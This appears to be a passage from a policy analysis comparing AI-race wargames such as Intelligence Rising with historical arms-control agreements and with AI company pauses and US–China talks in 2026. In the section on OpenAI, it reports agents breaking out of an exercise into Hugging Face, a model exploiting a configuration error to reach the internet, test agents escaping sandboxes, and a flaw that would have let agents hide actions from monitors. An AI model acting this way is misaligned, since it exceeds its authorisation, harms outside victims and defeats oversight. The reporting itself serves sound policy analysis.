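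Reddie and colleagues compare wargames with the alternatives. Real events provide fully realistic evidence, but they are rare, and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Mathematical models isolate causes well, but modelers have to assume how people behave. Researchers can use a survey to put the same question to many people, but respondents may describe their ideals instead of what they would actually do, and they don't have to deal with a rival's response. Wargames fall between these methods. Reddie and colleagues suggest combining methods, for example by using a game to find a plausible decision and a survey to put that decision to many more people.

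The reply that games show what is possible doesn't cover every claim in the Intelligence Rising study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that defections were common, that companies "almost always" raced when research was public, and that good outcomes almost always require coordination. These are claims about rates or causes, and a list of possible events can't support them.

### An experiment on verification

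Researchers could test at least one of the causal claims, that verification makes players less likely to cheat, by comparing games with and without inspections. They should assign groups to the two versions at random, because players who choose to set up inspections may be more cautious people who would have kept their word anyway.

Suppose that players break 70% of agreements without inspections and 40% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

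[1.96√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84√(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / 0.30² ≈ 42

games with an agreement. The 0.55 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% chance.

At the pace of the original study, 84 games would take about seven and a half years. If the researchers also had to wait for players to agree on a treaty, and one game in ten produced one, they would need 840 games and about 75 years. Starting every game just after the teams have signed would be much quicker, but it would only test whether players keep a treaty, not whether they would negotiate one.

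The researchers should count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. Under the rules of Intelligence Rising, inspections make cheating harder, so successful cheating would become rarer even if the players' intentions stayed the same. The facilitator sees every team's research sheet and can tell who is working on forbidden projects without asking. People who don't know which treaty each group had could classify the sheets.

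The researchers could also test the defection check with the same 84 games. The facilitator would ask the secret question in half of the games with inspections and half of those without, so the researchers could still use all 84 games to measure both the effect of inspections and the effect of the question. They would need more games only to find out whether the question has a different effect when there are inspectors.

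Several other changes would remove problems described above. Facilitators who had not designed the game could rule by a fixed table instead of their own judgement. Players could receive money according to how well their team did and whether the world avoided a disaster, and they should not know which turn will be the last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how researchers can arrange some of this with human players. They paired participants randomly and anonymously, gave both the same information, and ran each race for at least five rounds and ten on average. The players represented companies and chose only between safe and unsafe development, which is very different from negotiating a treaty. The experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development, which resembles the facilitators' observation that teams became more dangerous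 when they were behind.

Such simplifications have drawbacks, because designers want a game that is useful for analysis, realistic and engaging, and improving one of these often harms another. Reddie and colleagues call this the wargamer's trilemma. If players can attempt anything, as in Intelligence Rising, researchers need far more games to separate the effects of each choice, but players with only two options may lose interest. A treaty experiment might compromise by fixing the scenario and the odds but letting the teams talk freely.

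The result could also be inconclusive. If players broke 23 of 42 agreements in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 21 percentage points either side of zero. The study could easily miss the effect of inspections that prevented a fifth of all defections. The researchers should therefore publish the interval and not just report that they found no effect.

### The call for repeated, controlled wargames

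Some wargamers have begun to run games as experiments. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer set out to develop a method for this in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021), and complain that "guild-like communities" of wargamers have often resisted advances in social science. They base their method on the International Crisis Wargame, in which teams with nuclear and cyber expertise play a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers change parts of the scenario and compare what the teams do with nuclear weapons.

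Reddie and colleagues also discuss a game about cyber conflict that Jensen and Valeriano ran with more than 250 players, including students, officials and military officers. Each player received one of four briefings, which differed in whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. These examples show that controlled games with many people are practical. But in both games the opponent follows a script, so neither could test an agreement that two sides must keep.

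League and Dawson argued in September 2026 that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they had reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough control games. They blamed limited resources more than carelessness. Results can vary with players' backgrounds and daily moods, and with the adjudicators and rules. League and Dawson thought that even a well-funded programme with human players could not afford all the experiments needed to separate these causes.

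League and Dawson therefore propose three stages of experiments with language models. The first would run a single scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether the model chooses its own goals and whether it picks moves from a menu or writes them freely, to find out whether escalation comes from the model or from the structure of the game. Next, they would change historical scenarios step by step to see when a model stops repeating history and responds to the situation in the game. In League and Dawson's own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before. The last and most expensive stage would test whether the findings hold for other models.

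The first design would also suit human players. One group could be told to win and another to pursue whatever its country would want, with both playing under the same AI treaty. This would separate the effect of the goal from that of the inspections. League and Dawson agree with other wargamers that we mostly learn about models from games between models. They still want to study these games because they expect people and AIs to make future decisions together. For treaties between human leaders, their call for control groups is probably more useful than their use of models as players.

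### What players learn

Since Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, we might also judge it by what its players learn. The facilitators believe it can change players' beliefs a great deal. They saw people become more willing to discuss dramatic changes from AI, more humble about their plans, and more aware of why rivals behave as they do. Players' concerns also shifted during a game, from issues like data privacy and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks. But the technology becomes more dangerous as the game goes on, so players may just have been responding to the latest turn.

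Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as impressions and mention a separate project that uses surveys and interviews. In their 2024 preprint, they attributed that project to Mani and colleagues, presumably including Lara Mani, who helped develop the online version. No results seem to have appeared yet.

Survey results can mislead when many players don't answer the survey after a game. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a wargame about manipulating social media, in which 256 students from Australian universities answered a survey before the game but only 83 answered the one afterwards. The researchers compared each person's answers before and after, which is better than comparing two different groups but doesn't show what the missing students learned. Suppose that such a game changed the minds of 64 of the 256 students, and that 43 of these answered the second survey along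 with 40 of the others. The survey would suggest that about half of the students had changed their minds, when only a quarter had.

Researchers could evaluate Intelligence Rising more rigorously by inviting twice as many people as they needed and choosing at random who played first. Everyone would answer the same questions before the first games and again a few months later, before the second half played. Without that comparison, researchers might credit the game with changes that came from the news. For example, someone who played in October 2022 and answered a follow-up survey in January 2023 might have changed their views because ChatGPT was released in between.

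## Do real pauses and agreements go the way the games suggest?

Another way to test the games is to compare them with history. Rivals have often promised to give up dangerous technologies, sometimes with inspections. The four cases below are too few to estimate how often rivals cheat, and they are well known partly because they turned out so differently. But unlike the players of Intelligence Rising, the governments involved had lawyers, ministries and years to think.

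### A test ban that rested on promises

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government declared that it would stop, without signing an agreement. After two last Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three carried out a weapons test for almost three years.

Each side could detect a distant explosion in the atmosphere, for example by its radioactive debris. Small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow on each other's soil. The American government also decided for itself what counted as a test, and in 1960 and 1961 its scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields.

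At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. More than 50 others followed within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had been getting ready while its promise still held. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

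The promise had already weakened by then. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited that test as a reason to resume. The companies that had not signed the Singapore Agreement caused the same kind of problem.

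The unverified agreement between bitter rivals lasted nearly three years, and the side that broke it said so publicly. That is more encouraging than the typical agreement in Intelligence Rising. But because of the secret preparations, President Kennedy decided never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. The negotiators of the 1963 treaty limited it to tests that each side could detect with its own instruments, so it banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground.

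### The weapons programme behind a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that it founded within two years of signing. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one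 of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Even in the games, few deceptions are this thorough. The case also weakens the hope that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years before someone as senior as Pasechnik came forward, there was one such defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 500 people would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a given year. In the earlier example, where each person had a 1 in 200 chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure was 92%. An engineer today has easier ways to contact foreigners than a Soviet microbiologist had, so the chance for a Chinese AI project may lie between these two figures.

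Distrust seems to have kept the programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their sites in December 1991.

### Withdrawing weapons without inspectors

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its short-range nuclear weapons based on land and remove those on its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. President Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. These "presidential nuclear initiatives" were parallel announcements, with no treaty and no inspections.

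Both countries took thousands of warheads out of service. Russia collected the weapons from the other Soviet republics by the middle of 1992, but it seems not to have destroyed everything it promised to, and American officials have accused it of falling short. Nobody outside Russia can say by how much, because neither country ever let the other count its warheads. Most outside estimates of Russia's remaining short-range warheads run from 1,000 to 2,000.

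Neither the biological treaty nor the withdrawals of 1991 had inspections, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start and largely carried out the withdrawals. This was probably because the two sides' aims were different in 1991. Soviet leaders had thought that biological weapons would give them an advantage. In 1991 both governments feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, so each wanted the other's weapons locked away. Each also had little use for many of its own. In terms of the payoff model, the danger outweighed the prize. An unverified agreement on AI would have better prospects if both governments came to fear an advanced system the way Bush and Gorbachev feared a stray warhead, and much worse prospects if either saw it as a way to win.

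### Inspections and what they missed

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors counted the other's missiles at declared bases, watched the other side destroy them, and kept a permanent post at the gates of one factory in the other country. By the 1991 deadline, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

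The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which American intelligence had found without inspectors. Russia denied it. Continued inspections might well have missed the missile, since they covered only declared sites and Russia could develop it elsewhere. Inspectors limited to declared data centres could likewise miss work at undeclared ones.

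In the payoff model, detection deters cheating because the victim soon goes back to racing. But the United States complained about the Russian missile for about five years before leaving the INF Treaty in 2019. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never signed, had built many missiles of this kind. The INF Treaty still did far better than the biological treaty. It brought more than a decade of inspections and the removal of a whole class of weapons, which supports the facilitators' view that rigorous verification helps. But the Russian missile shows that a country may discover cheating and still fail to stop it.

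### Companies that stopped, and one that withdrew its promise

AI companies have begun to make the kinds of decisions players face. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The games would lead us to expect this from a company that would fall behind by pausing alone. But unlike most players who defected, Anthropic changed its promise in public.

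OpenAI's behaviour later in the year fits less well. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, left their assigned exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, the pause in training for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

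In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported in the same period that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

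OpenAI kept back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety, which no team did in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. This doesn't necessarily contradict the games, because the players were deciding about transformative AI, while GPT-6.1 Astra was one product in a series. OpenAI could keep selling the previous model and release a safer one later, but a team that waited might never get another chance.

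An invented example shows how a company's decision to wait or deploy can depend on what it would lose if a rival overtook it. Suppose waiting lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points but gives a rival a 30% chance of getting ahead, and a disaster would be a loss of 20 for the company. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2. If being overtaken would mean losing only some sales, worth 1, the expected loss from waiting is 0.30 × 1 = 0.3, so the company would wait. If the rival's lead would be permanent and also a loss of 20, the expected loss from waiting is 0.30 × 20 = 6, so the company would deploy, even with the same concern for safety.

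The game also has no way to represent an 11-day pause, because each turn lasts two years. In effect, a team about to deploy had to choose between going ahead and giving its rivals two years to advance. Some of those players might have accepted an 11-day delay to repair a known fault.

OpenAI also had reasons for caution that the players lacked. When its agents attack other organisations, the company has to deal with the victims, and by late October it had informed more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity. In the game, an unsafe system harms everybody at once, usually when it is too late to learn from the mistake. The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company will stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing and visible failure. They are weak evidence of what it would do if it were one step from a decisive lead and nothing had gone wrong yet.

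### Promises to "pace the frontier"

None of these pauses was an agreement. The first public move towards one came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that safety work needs time to keep up, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

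The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's three-step plan. First, each company would give a team of independent evaluators permanent access to its work, much like employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected some of the coordination between companies to need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

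Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for a similar approach, modeled on the pharmaceutical industry, in which laboratories would continue to experiment freely but a new system would have to pass safety tests before its release.

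A delay on releases would be easier to check than a limit on research, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. But it would not have prevented the incidents that led OpenAI to pause, which happened during testing and research. It also would not slow the race itself. In Intelligence Rising, a company that kept researching and promised only to delay its products could still be ahead of everyone else on the last turn.

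The evaluators could check whether a company follows the training and security practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine a model while it is still in training. A review of OpenAI by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, illustrates some of the benefits and limits of such checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

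A slowdown is harder to verify than security, because the companies have not agreed on a speed. Suppose a company doubles the computing power it uses for training in the next year. An evaluator with access to every machine could confirm the increase, but without an agreed limit she could not tell whether the company had broken its word.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motive for seeking a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order may benefit the leader. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw companies in the game talk about safety and race anyway, and Anthropic's actions in 2026 allow the same two readings. It dropped a promise to pause in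 February and asked for a joint slowdown in September, which fits both a company that wants everyone to slow down but refuses to fall behind alone and a company that cares only about its lead.

Giving outside evaluators access is some evidence of sincerity, because they may find things the company would prefer to hide. Most players in the games offered less, since they rarely gave priority to audits. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes some of this but argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, also induces others to race. A law would apply even to companies that had made no promises, but only in the country that passed it.

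### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. It took place during a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, since the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese announcement had almost the same wording but kept the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

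RAND's players in Robot Insurgency had wished for such a channel, but it does not limit anyone's research. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

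Much of the channel still has to be designed. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

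A government that receives a warning will also want to know whether it is true. If Soviet officials had had a channel for reporting biological incidents in 1979, they would presumably have used it to blame the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. Such a channel would work best when both sides gain from honesty, as when an AI agent that nobody controls is spreading through both countries' networks, and worst when an honest report would expose a secret project.

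Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control.

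The understanding is therefore vaguer than the promises of 1958 or 1991, which each government made publicly and in its own words. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the unanswered question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Monitoring it would be very difficult, because a weapon that waits for a human order looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrower agreement that covers the most dangerous case.

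The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had meanwhile set their next dialogue for 27 November, though no public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by the following day. The talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them, much as a clash at sea stopped the AI talks for a round in the Singapore game. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. VOA expects Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

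### Why neither government wants to slow down

The American government has refused to restrain AI. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said rushed regulation would lose the race to China. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump sounded slightly more open to regulation. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Three days before the summit, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

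China's leaders have spoken more often about the danger. In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI. But according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese government rejects a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Amodei's essay gave it grounds for this view, because he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible and supported limits on China's access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and protect an American monopoly. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, supports dialogue but calls it contradictory for Washington to ask for cooperation while restricting technology exports.

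In the AI Futures Project's second game, the sides were reversed, and a worried China could not interest the United States in a pause. In reality, the country that is ahead thinks a slowdown would help its rival catch up, while the country that is behind thinks it would be kept there. Both can be right about the same proposal if it doesn't settle who will be ahead when the pause ends.

Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, suggests getting round this with what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would work to reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This requires neither trust nor verification, and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991 suggest that parallel steps can achieve something. The approach would cover measures that barely set a country back in the race, such as securing its laboratories against runaway agents, but it would not persuade either government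 to give up a lead.

### Could a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could still make a pact with real limits. She used to lead the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. She accepts that restraint depends on confidence in the rival, and that Washington and Beijing will not agree on values, censorship or military use. But she argues that neither gains if an AI copies itself beyond anyone's control or helps someone build a biological weapon.

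She therefore wants them to negotiate when to brake, rather than the general speed of AI. They would agree in advance on early warning signs. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow or stop certain kinds of development before anyone reached it.

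This kind of conditional promise is easy to sign because nobody has to stop today. It also avoids some of the haste that ruined agreements in the last turns of Intelligence Rising, since the parties would settle the terms before the crisis. But the temptation to cheat would be strongest when a warning sign appeared, because a country close to a decisive capability would have the most to gain from hiding the evidence.

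Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims to make detection likely enough and penalties high enough that complying is the better choice. Higher penalties can partly make up for weaker detection, and vice versa. With the first set of numbers from the payoff model, inspectors had to catch about 43% of cheats to deter cheating on a rival who complies. If they catch only 30%, an extra penalty of 3 for those caught has the same effect, because cheating is then worth 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × (3 − 3) = 7, the same as complying. If they catch 20%, the penalty has to be 8, which is more than the agreement is worth to either side.

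It is unclear who could impose such a penalty. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries as risky. This works on small and medium-sized economies, but the task force has never blacklisted a great power. The United States and China could punish each other with tariffs or export controls, but they already use both for other reasons, so threatening to impose them would deter less.

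The title of Wagman's article also slightly overstates her argument. Detection and penalties reduce the trust that a pact needs, as in the payoff model, but the pact still needs some. Only one of her warning signs, the use of computing power, is even partly visible from outside. To learn how much of a Chinese company's research is now done by AI alone, or how its models behave in safety tests, American inspectors would have to see its internal records, and Chinese inspectors would have to see the same records at OpenAI and Anthropic.
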